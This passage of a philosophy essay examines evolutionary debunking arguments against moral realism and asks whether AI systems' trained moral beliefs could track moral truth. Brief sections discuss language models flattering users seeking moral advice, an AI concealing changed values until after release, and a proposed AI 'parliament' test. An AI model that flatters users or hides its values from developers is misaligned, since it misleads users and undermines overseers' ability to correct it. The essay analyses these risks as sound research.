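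A natural reply is that we can correct for evolution's influence by reflecting on our values, many of which we have changed over the centuries. Street agrees that reflection has had a great influence, but she points out that we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, together with the non-moral facts. If evolution has distorted our value judgements as a whole, we have nothing reliable to correct them with. Shafer-Landau suggests that some of our values may have escaped evolution's influence, because compassion for vulnerable strangers and concern for future generations don't look like ways of leaving more descendants. He acknowledges that such beliefs might still be indirect products of selection, for example if concern for strangers began as an extension of concern for kin.

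Realists might instead say there is a relation. The obvious one is that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors do better, so selection favoured *tracking*, or forming beliefs by a process that is sensitive to whether they are true. Derek Parfit similarly suggested that we may have been selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed.

Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks her own, the *adaptive link* account, is much better. Just as a reflex links a hot surface to pulling one's hand away, the judgement that one should repay help links receiving help to giving it. The link was useful because of what it made our ancestors do, whether or not the judgement was true.

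The adaptive link account is simpler, since it does without independent moral truths. It is also clearer, because it is hard to say what an animal would gain by detecting a moral truth. Knowing that there is a fire nearby helps an animal avoid being burned, but a moral truth of the sort most realists have in mind cannot injure anyone. Finally, the account covers values that we now think mistaken. If favouring one's group helped our ancestors to reproduce, that explains why people readily think that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of their own group. A realist who says that selection favoured moral insight can hardly attribute this prejudice to that insight without calling the prejudice true.

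I find this hard to answer, and few of Street's critics try very hard to defend the tracking account. They have mostly attacked her next claim, that realists have no third option because any relation between selection and independent moral truths would have to be a tracking relation.

Street's own response is to give up realism. Under *constructivism*, what is valuable for an agent depends on that agent's own evaluative attitudes. In the version she sketches, you have a reason to do something if you would still judge that you do after making all your value judgements coherent with one another. She offers this version as an example and does not defend it in detail. If it is right, the match between our attitudes and the truths about what we have reason to do is no coincidence, because selection helped to give us those attitudes and the truths are constructed from them.

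People can still make mistakes on this view. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that belief would not survive comparison with his other values. But thoughtful creatures with the values of lions might have reason to do things that we have no reason to do, without either of us overlooking a moral truth. There would then be no single set of moral truths for them and us to converge on.

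### Three third-factor replies

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, argues that the real difficulty for realists is to explain the correlation between our beliefs about what we ought to do and the independent truths. Usually we explain such a correlation by saying that the facts caused the beliefs, or that the beliefs made the facts what they are. A realist like Enoch can say neither, because he thinks moral truths are independent of us and cause nothing. But two things can also be correlated because a third explains both, as hot weather explains why ice-cream sales and sunburn rise together. A *third-factor explanation* of moral knowledge likewise uses some further fact to account for both our moral beliefs and the moral truths.

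Enoch's own third factor is survival. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Actions that promote survival are therefore good, at least in that respect.
3. Selection favoured creatures that believed such actions to be good, because the belief made them act that way.
4. Selection therefore tended to give us true beliefs about which actions are good.

In Enoch's account, our ancestors came to value what kept them alive, which happened to be good. Their values therefore matched what was good without their needing to detect goodness. Enoch calls this match a pre-established harmony.

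Enoch's explanation may seem to replace one coincidence with another. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), he replies that it is unclear whether evolution could have "aimed" at anything except survival and reproduction, that one coincidence is better than a great many, and that some luck probably lies behind our ability to do mathematics as well. He also thinks that the match he has to explain between our moral beliefs and the moral truth is modest. Nobody claims that people are infallible about morality, and if selection gave us even a roughly sound starting point, reasoning could improve on it. That would answer Street's point about reflection, since her argument assumed that our starting point was no better than chance.

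Still, the premise that survival is good supports less than it seems to. Selection favours survival only where it helps reproduction. Pacific salmon, for example, die soon after they spawn. Driving a weaker tribe off good land may also have helped our ancestors to survive. By Enoch's premises, an ancestor who thought this good was right in one respect. But most of us want to know whether it was wrong overall, and the argument doesn't show how selection would have helped us to find out.

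Erik Wielenberg published a different reply in 2010, based on rights. It has something like this form:

1. Any creature with certain cognitive faculties has moral rights.
2. Nobody can believe that they have rights without having those faculties.
3. Evolution gave human beings the faculties, and through them the ability to believe that they have rights.
4. Anyone who believes that they have rights is therefore correct.

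Here the third factor is the faculties, which make the belief both possible and true. The connection is tighter than Enoch's because the belief cannot be false if the premises hold. According to Shafer-Landau, Wielenberg takes the link between faculties and rights to be a conceptual truth, part of what it means to have rights. But Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* points out that the argument assumes that rights exist and that they rest on these faculties. Wielenberg appeals to wide agreement about the second assumption, but a debunker can say that evolution explains this agreement too.

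Wielenberg's argument also covers very little of morality. Its premises support our belief in our own rights, but by themselves they give no reason to think that people are good at recognising the rights of others. A slave-owner and the people he enslaved would all have been correct to believe that they themselves had rights. But his belief that the people he enslaved had none would have been false, because they had the same faculties as he did.

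Skarsaune's reply in *Darwin and Moral Realism* is the most careful of the three because it does not start from a moral premise. He considers what follows if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for the person who feels them, and what follows if not.

1. Selection made us enjoy things that helped our ancestors to reproduce, such as nourishing food and the welfare of our children, and made harmful things painful.
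2. We tend to value what we enjoy and to think badly of what hurts us.
3. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, many of the values we acquired in this way are correct, and there is a relation between selection and the truth about value.
4. If pleasure is not usually good, or pain not usually bad, then many or most of our value judgements are false, and a theory that says so is only reporting the facts.

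Skarsaune numbers the two sides of the dilemma in the opposite order from Street. His "first horn" is that there is a relation, and his "second horn" is that there is none. (At the end of his discussion of the case in which pleasure and pain don't have their usual value, his draft names the first horn where his own labels require the second.)

The fourth step is the most original. If pain is not usually bad, then we are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic, and so we are wrong about a great deal. We would be wrong whatever theory we held, so it is no objection to realism that it implies widespread error in this case.

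Street had anticipated an appeal to pain. She asks whether a sensation can be a pain if the person feeling it has no urge to be rid of it. If it can, a patient with a broken leg might take a miracle drug and come to enjoy the sensation, and it is hard to believe that it would still give him a reason to stop it. If it cannot, the badness of pain depends partly on an attitude, the sufferer's aversion, and Street concludes that realism about pain is false.

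Skarsaune replies that this caricatures realism. Realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel never denied that pain involves disliking something. They hold that pain is bad even if the sufferer sincerely judges that it is not. This seems right to me. A friend's dislike of strawberry ice cream can make it better to bring vanilla to a party, and a realist can accept that as long as the underlying principle that such dislikes matter does not depend on our attitudes.

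Even if my pain is bad for me, Skarsaune's argument doesn't show that you have any reason to relieve it, and much of morality is about other people's pain. His argument also requires that selection shaped our values mainly through pleasure and pain. He suggests that other inherited tendencies are weaker, since Christians reject the urge to repay harm with harm and Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism. But people can reject a tendency and still have it, and Skarsaune says he doesn't expect these remarks to settle the issue.

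### The circularity objection

Each reply can conclude that our moral beliefs are in fact reliable only by assuming a moral truth of the kind in dispute. Enoch assumes that survival is good, and Wielenberg assumes that rights exist. Skarsaune's conditional claims don't assume that pain is bad, but we can't tell from them which of his two cases we are in. If we have to suspend judgement about that, we are in the same position as in the pill case.

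Philosophers descended from lions could argue that killing a rival's cubs is good, that selection favoured males who believed so, and that selection therefore gave males true beliefs about killing cubs. This argument has the same form as Enoch's. We would reject its first premise, but they might equally reject ours, and the form of the argument doesn't show which side is right.

Defenders of third-factor explanations answer that every basic faculty is in the same position. We think selection gave us fairly accurate eyesight because animals that could not see cliffs would have fallen off them. But we know about cliffs, and the danger of falling off them, by looking. Shafer-Landau argues that if we had to suspend judgement about everything we perceive, we could never show that perception is reliable. He quotes the philosopher Karl Schafer's point that the evidence for evolution itself comes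 from perception. A debunker who doesn't let us use any faculty to defend its own reliability must therefore give up the evidence for evolution as well as morality.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such circularity is always a fault, but it doesn't remove the worry about the lions. If the cliff were somewhere else, we would see it there, whereas selection would have made us value survival even if it were worthless. Realists often reply that basic moral truths are necessary, so survival could not have been worthless. Shafer-Landau thinks this doesn't settle the matter, because people can believe a necessary truth for bad reasons. For example, if a hypnotist made you believe a correct theorem, you still wouldn't know that it was true.

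Shafer-Landau also says that the comparison with perception is of limited use to someone who already has doubts. Suppose you are dizzy from being spun round, and someone asks you to point west. Your feeling that west is to your left can't restore your confidence in your sense of direction, because it comes from that same sense, so you need a landmark. For the same reason, he says, people who are unsure whether the debunking argument works may use moral beliefs to answer it only once they have found some other fault in it. He thinks he has found several, including the lack of evidence that selection has influenced all our moral thinking.

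Moral insight may be an exercise of our ability to know things by thinking alone, such as that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time. If so, that ability's success elsewhere would be independent evidence that moral insight works. Street argues against moral insight being a lucky by-product of some other ability, because she thinks it would have to be highly specialised, like an eye, and eyes don't arise by accident. A general ability to reason would not need to be specialised in that way. But the moral truths most plausibly free of evolutionary influence have rather little content. One of Michael Huemer's examples is that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Nobody could work out from this that cruelty is wrong. Shafer-Landau himself says that the question is still open.

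Schechter's *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics* tries to avoid the circularity by reading Street's challenge as a demand for explanation. Realists say that people are fairly reliable about morality, a striking fact that their theory seems unable to explain. The explanation they owe may use things we already believe. A detective explaining how a witness came to be right about a robbery can take it for granted that the robbery happened. In the same way, a realist explaining how we came to believe that survival is good may take it for granted that it is. Evolution hardly matters on this reading, because realists would owe an explanation even without evolutionary theory.

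Schechter considers third-factor explanations the most plausible direct reply, but he thinks they may not explain why the things that selection favours should also be good. He points out that constructivists may have a similar problem. Moral truths could depend on our attitudes in many ways, and constructivists have to explain why the truths mostly match our moral beliefs and not their opposites. He concludes that nobody has yet established that either realists or their rivals can meet the challenge.

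Schechter's reading helps people who still trust their moral beliefs and wonder how they could have come to be right, but it offers less to people who have lost that trust. They might say that they are more certain that cruelty is wrong than they could ever be of a philosophical argument. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* quotes a rejoinder that the evolutionary explanation also accounts for this feeling of certainty, even if the belief is false.

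If third-factor explanations succeed, human moral beliefs may be fairly reliable, assuming that survival, pleasure, or the possession of certain faculties has the moral importance we think it has. That would defeat Street's claim that realists must choose between bad science and an incredible coincidence. It would not prove those moral assumptions or settle whether the explanations extend to machines.

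Third-factor replies may not even cover all of human morality. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the position of women have changed far too quickly for natural selection to be the cause. Huemer takes humanity's movement towards broadly liberal values as evidence that people have come to know moral truths better. But societies can pass on errors as easily as truths, and Street notes that any sufficiently strong influence on our values could give rise to a version of her dilemma. To answer a cultural version, realists would have to explain how the causes of these changes are connected to moral truth, and the goodness of survival does not explain that.

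## Would an artificial reasoner's moral beliefs track moral truth?

Natural selection did not produce AI systems, so Street's argument does not apply to them as it stands. But if the causes of a machine's moral beliefs had nothing to do with moral truth, the machine could be right only by luck. The main cause would be training, and what developers reward could influence a machine's values as deeply as selection for reproduction influenced ours.

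### Learning morality from people

A language model absorbs values from human writing, and developers usually also train it to give the kind of answer that human raters prefer. Suppose such a model says that parents should put their own children before strangers. It says so because people often write this and seldom rate it poorly, partly because natural selection favoured parents who looked after their young. The model has acquired an evolved attitude indirectly, so any doubt that Street casts on the parents' belief extends to the model's.

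Third-factor explanations carry over in the same way. If survival is good, and selection therefore gave people some true beliefs about what is good, a model that copies those beliefs will have true ones too. Like our ancestors, it doesn't need to detect goodness to have them. But copying can't make a model more reliable than the people it learned from, except that pooling the opinions of millions of writers can cancel out errors that differ from person to person. Pooling can't cancel an error that nearly everyone shares, and a bias produced by natural selection would probably be shared that widely.

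Ratings can introduce further errors. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, notes that language models asked for moral advice often tell users that they are in the right. Lu connects this tendency with training on human preferences. This resembles Street's adaptive link account, except that moral judgments are selected for satisfying users rather than for helping ancestors leave surviving descendants.

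Lu doubts that current models reason morally at all, and reserves the term "AI's own ethics" for a system that works out moral principles for itself, intends to act on them, and revises them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu thinks such a system's ethics would be very unlikely to originate in emotion or social life, though ours may have. But if the system learned to reason from human writing, its sense of which principles are plausible would probably come from people too.

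### An agent trained to make paperclips

Developers could also train an agent towards a target that has nothing to do with human morality. Enoch's third-factor explanation is about people, but we can test it on such an agent by putting "paperclips" where he has "survival":

1. The existence of paperclips is at least somewhat good.
2. Actions that produce paperclips are therefore good, at least in that respect.
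3. Training favoured versions of the agent that believed such actions to be good, because the belief made them act that way.
4. Training therefore tended to give the agent true beliefs about which actions are good.

If paperclips have no value in themselves, the first premise is false and training has given the agent false beliefs. Its beliefs match the moral truth only if the target happens to be good. Greater intelligence would make the agent better at producing paperclips, but the argument does not imply that it would also get better at noticing that they are worthless.

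The agent could even conclude that it was unlikely to be wrong. In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Locke (2020) set out reasoning like Enoch's for the belief that feeding one's children is good. They call a belief *safe* if the believer could not easily have been mistaken. Feeding children could not easily have failed to help them survive, and selection could not easily have failed to make us approve of it. So if survival is good, the belief is safe. Given its own first premise, the agent could argue in the same way that its belief about bending wire is safe.

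Korman and Locke accept the circularity because they think we may trust our moral beliefs by default, as we trust perception. But they argue that we may no longer do so once we concede that moral facts play no part in explaining those beliefs. Suppose you have been asking a Magic 8-Ball who has a crush on you, and then realise that it is only a toy. You should drop the beliefs it gave you, and you can't use them to argue that it was reliable.

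If Korman and Locke are right, the argument fails for both Enoch and the machine. If they are wrong, and we can still trust our moral beliefs despite the concession, it is hard to see why the machine couldn't trust its own. Enoch could consistently answer that his premise is true and the machine's is false, but that answer relies on our own moral judgement about paperclips. The lecture slides *Debunking Arguments* quote the philosopher Regina Rini's general point that nobody can say a process fails to track moral truth without making some moral judgements.

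Enoch's answer is that people are fairly reliable about morality because selection happened to favour something good. An agent with a different history would not share this luck. So even if third-factor explanations succeed completely, they don't show that all sufficiently intelligent agents would reach the same moral beliefs, and they give some reason to expect that agents with arbitrary targets would not.

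The third premise also assumes that the agent has beliefs about what is good, but an agent that ranks actions by how many paperclips it expects them to produce may not need any. If evolutionary debunking arguments succeed, they support Bostrom's suggestion that a highly intelligent agent might lack motivating moral beliefs. If people owe their moral beliefs to their evolutionary history, we have little reason to expect the same beliefs in an intelligent machine that neither shares that history nor learns from people.

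Under Street's constructivism, the agent has reason to produce paperclips if it would still value them after making all its values coherent. In that case, it would not be making a mistake, though people would have different reasons, including good reasons to stop it. Lu complains that relativism, a related view, can describe a moral clash between humans and a superintelligence but offers little help in deciding what to do about it. Relativists often ask us to imagine growing up in another culture and making its judgements, but Lu doubts that anyone can imagine this for a superintelligence.

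### Reaching ethics by reason alone

A believer in convergence could say that the paperclip agent has not yet applied its intelligence to ethics. People have discovered that there are infinitely many prime numbers, although knowing this did not help our ancestors survive or reproduce. Perhaps a powerful reasoner could work out morality in the same way, whatever its training had rewarded.

The best-known argument for this kind of moral knowledge comes from de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They begin with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who found two conflicting principles equally compelling. *Rational egoism* is the principle that each of us has reason to promote only our own good. According to *universal benevolence*, nobody's good matters more than anybody else's from an impartial point of view.

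In their view, evolution gives us a reason to prefer universal benevolence. Selection can explain why we favour ourselves and our families, which undermines the appeal of egoism, but it can't easily explain why anyone would think a stranger's good as important as their own child's. They attribute that thought to a general ability to reason, which selection favoured because it was useful, and which also lets us grasp necessary truths that were of no use.

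Crisp (2025), in an article that reuses their title, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, explains that if universal benevolence is true and knowable by thought alone, we should expect rational beings to converge on it, other things equal. Clever machines would presumably do so too.

Crisp objects that egoism escapes debunking at least as well. Selection favours animals that care about their relatives as well as themselves, whereas a pure egoist would be indifferent to its own young. Even if selfishness was useful, that would not discredit egoism, any more than the usefulness of arithmetic casts doubt on 7 + 5 = 12. Crisp has since become more sceptical about self-interest, partly because he now takes more seriously the Buddhist idea that there is no lasting self. He also thinks that philosophers who disagree with equally capable colleagues should suspend judgement,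 and that agreement among moral philosophers looks as distant as it did a century ago.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, finds a deeper problem, which is that universal benevolence requires giving everyone's good equal weight but doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. Most of us would say that suffering is bad for people, and natural selection easily explains this belief, since animals that found injury painful were more likely to avoid it and leave descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit egoism, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that the belief about suffering survives rational reflection, but many people say the same about favouring their own families. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that benevolence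 is itself open to debunking.

A machine might find Kahane's gap harder to fill than we do. It could accept universal benevolence but, never having felt pain, not know what is good or bad for anyone. If its training had led it to think that a person's good consists of owning paperclips, it would try to give everyone paperclips, favoring no one. Kahane considers the reply that we can tell that pain is bad just by feeling it, but he doubts that being aware of a pain is the same as being aware of its badness. If the reply is right, some moral knowledge depends on feelings that a machine might lack, and reason alone would not be enough to acquire it.

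Street's point about reflection applies here too, since a machine that reasons flawlessly from the values it acquired in training may never test them. *Can rational reflection save moral knowledge from debunking* argues that realists need an autonomous foundation for moral reflection but cannot supply one.

Defenders of moral reasoning often point to mathematics. Numbers, like moral truths, don't cause anything, yet machines can discover truths about them, so perhaps they could discover truths about goodness too. But a simple program can check each line of an AI's mathematical proof against fixed rules, so we can accept the proof without trusting the AI's insight, however it found the proof and whatever its training rewarded.

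Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, draw a similar contrast. They imagine simple programs checking the steps of a 10,000-line proof, which would be too much work for people. A language model might likewise learn to check whether the conclusion of a debunking argument follows from its premises. Deciding whether the premises are true is much harder, because it involves ethics, the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of science together. There is no agreed way to divide that problem into parts that a machine could check separately.

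Mathematical proofs also rest on unproved axioms, but mathematicians largely agree about which axioms to use, and someone who doubts an axiom can still accept that a theorem follows from it. Such conditional results are less useful in ethics. An agent that doubts whether suffering is bad will not change its plans on learning that, if suffering is bad, the plans are wrong.

Lu compares moral discovery with Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors, some of which learned purely by playing against themselves, developed new strategies that professional players began to study and adopt. Lu suggests that if an AI developed new moral principles and people learned from them, we might have grounds to say that it had an ethics of its own. But this wouldn't give us grounds to believe the principles. We could tell that AlphaGo's strange moves were good because they won games, whereas people might adopt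 a strange moral principle simply because they found it flattering. A machine might still reach moral truth by reasoning, but we would have no comparable way to find out that it had.

### Would agreement among AIs be evidence?

If many AIs reached the same moral conclusions, a realist might take this as a sign that they had found something real. How strong a sign it would be depends on how likely they would be to agree if there were no independent moral truths. Agreement multiplies the odds in favour of realism by

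P(agreement | realism) ÷ P(agreement | no realism).

Suppose a dozen models trained on much the same text would have a 95% chance of agreeing if realism were true and a 90% chance if it were false. With these illustrative figures, their agreement would raise the odds of realism by only about 6%. According to Lu, most current language models already give similar answers about the nature of human ethics, describing it as containing several universally true values that can conflict. Lu attributes this to the principles developers build in and to training on what people like to hear.

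Moral agreement between AIs with very different histories would be better evidence of moral truth. If one system had learned only to fold proteins and another only to run a power grid, and neither had read any human writing about morality, it would be surprising for both to conclude that cruelty is wrong if there were no moral truth to discover. The evidence would be strongest if the shared belief helped neither of them, because agents might come to share a useful belief whether or not it is true. For example, agents that deal with one another repeatedly might all learn to approve of keeping agreements because those who break them lose partners, even if breaking agreements were not wrong.

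Lu points out that there could be universal moral truths even if humans and AIs agreed about very few moral claims, because either side could be badly mistaken. Agreement would not prove that they were right either, since they could share a mistake. This is especially likely if the AIs learned their moral beliefs from people.

Lu thinks that reflection could bring humans and AIs together on some questions, since both can check their judgements for consistency and test them against reasons and counterexamples. But two perfectly consistent agents can still disagree because they started from different values. Lu also says that if there are moral facts, a superintelligence is much more likely than we are to discover them, and that its ethics might then seem alien or incomprehensible to us. But its ethics might seem just as alien if it had gone badly wrong.

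### Debunking and the choice of an AI's values

Developers have to give AIs some values without waiting for philosophers to agree. Dale and Saad examine how debunking arguments affect which values to choose. The most ambitious arguments conclude that human values are so mistaken that we cannot make a reasonable guess at the right ones. A developer who accepted this might tell an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, but Dale and Saad point out that the same argument would apply to the judgement that this is the right instruction.

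The blog post *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a hypothetical robot with a goal of this sort. The robot assumes that an envelope buried inside Mount Everest contains the correct ranking of possible worlds, and it treats its own intuitions as evidence of that ranking. It then learns that nothing connects its intuitions with the envelope. It has no other evidence, so as far as it can tell, the ranking could be anything. If it later finds that the envelope probably doesn't exist, it still doesn't fall back on its own desires, and it may keep acting on the small chance that the envelope is there.

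More modest arguments can also change which values a developer should choose. Suppose that people are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors. A developer who wants an AI to follow everyone's combined preferences might then have to reconsider excluding the preferences of digital minds. The problem remains under constructivism. Dale and Saad imagine someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong. If that person would give up this belief after reflecting with full information, including facts about how it evolved, the belief is false by the constructivist's standard.

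An AI might also come across a debunking argument by itself. If this first happened after its release, it might abandon values that had seemed secure in training. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by hiding the arguments, because the premises are scattered through huge amounts of text. An AI that noticed the arguments were missing might infer that someone had hidden them because they justified changing its values.

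Training an AI to respond to such arguments has its own dangers. It might learn to reject prejudice against animals as a product of tribal instincts, then reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason. It might also conceal its new values until after its release, as a child in a strict religious home may keep her doubts to herself until she leaves. And it would know that people chose its original values, and that people often influence one another in ways unrelated to truth.

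These dangers seem greatest for an AI whose goals depend on its beliefs about what is worth pursuing. The goal of Häggström's paperclip maximiser doesn't depend on a belief that paperclips are good, so a debunking argument would give it no reason to stop making them. An AI trained to care about having the right values would have more reason to change.

Dale and Saad think it is safer for AIs to change their values too little than too much, because an unsound response to debunking could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a sound one would not by itself make a dangerous AI safe. They therefore propose a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when a large share of its members agreed. An argument that misled some members would probably not mislead the others, so the parliament would do nothing, giving people time to correct the mistake. Dale and Saad accept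 that the proposal is less suited to situations where delay is dangerous, such as driving on a motorway.

They suggest a test with three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers would train the copies further so that one responds as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common sense. The copies would receive invented evidence that people think premature death is bad only because of how humans evolved. They would then vote as a parliament on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. The parliament would pass the test if at least one copy voted against the killing.

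Its safety depends on the members making different mistakes. Three copies of one model have learned from the same text, and further training in different moral theories may not remove the errors they share. Dale and Saad also mention using members with different designs and training data. This would give better protection, though systems that all learned from human writing would still have much in common.
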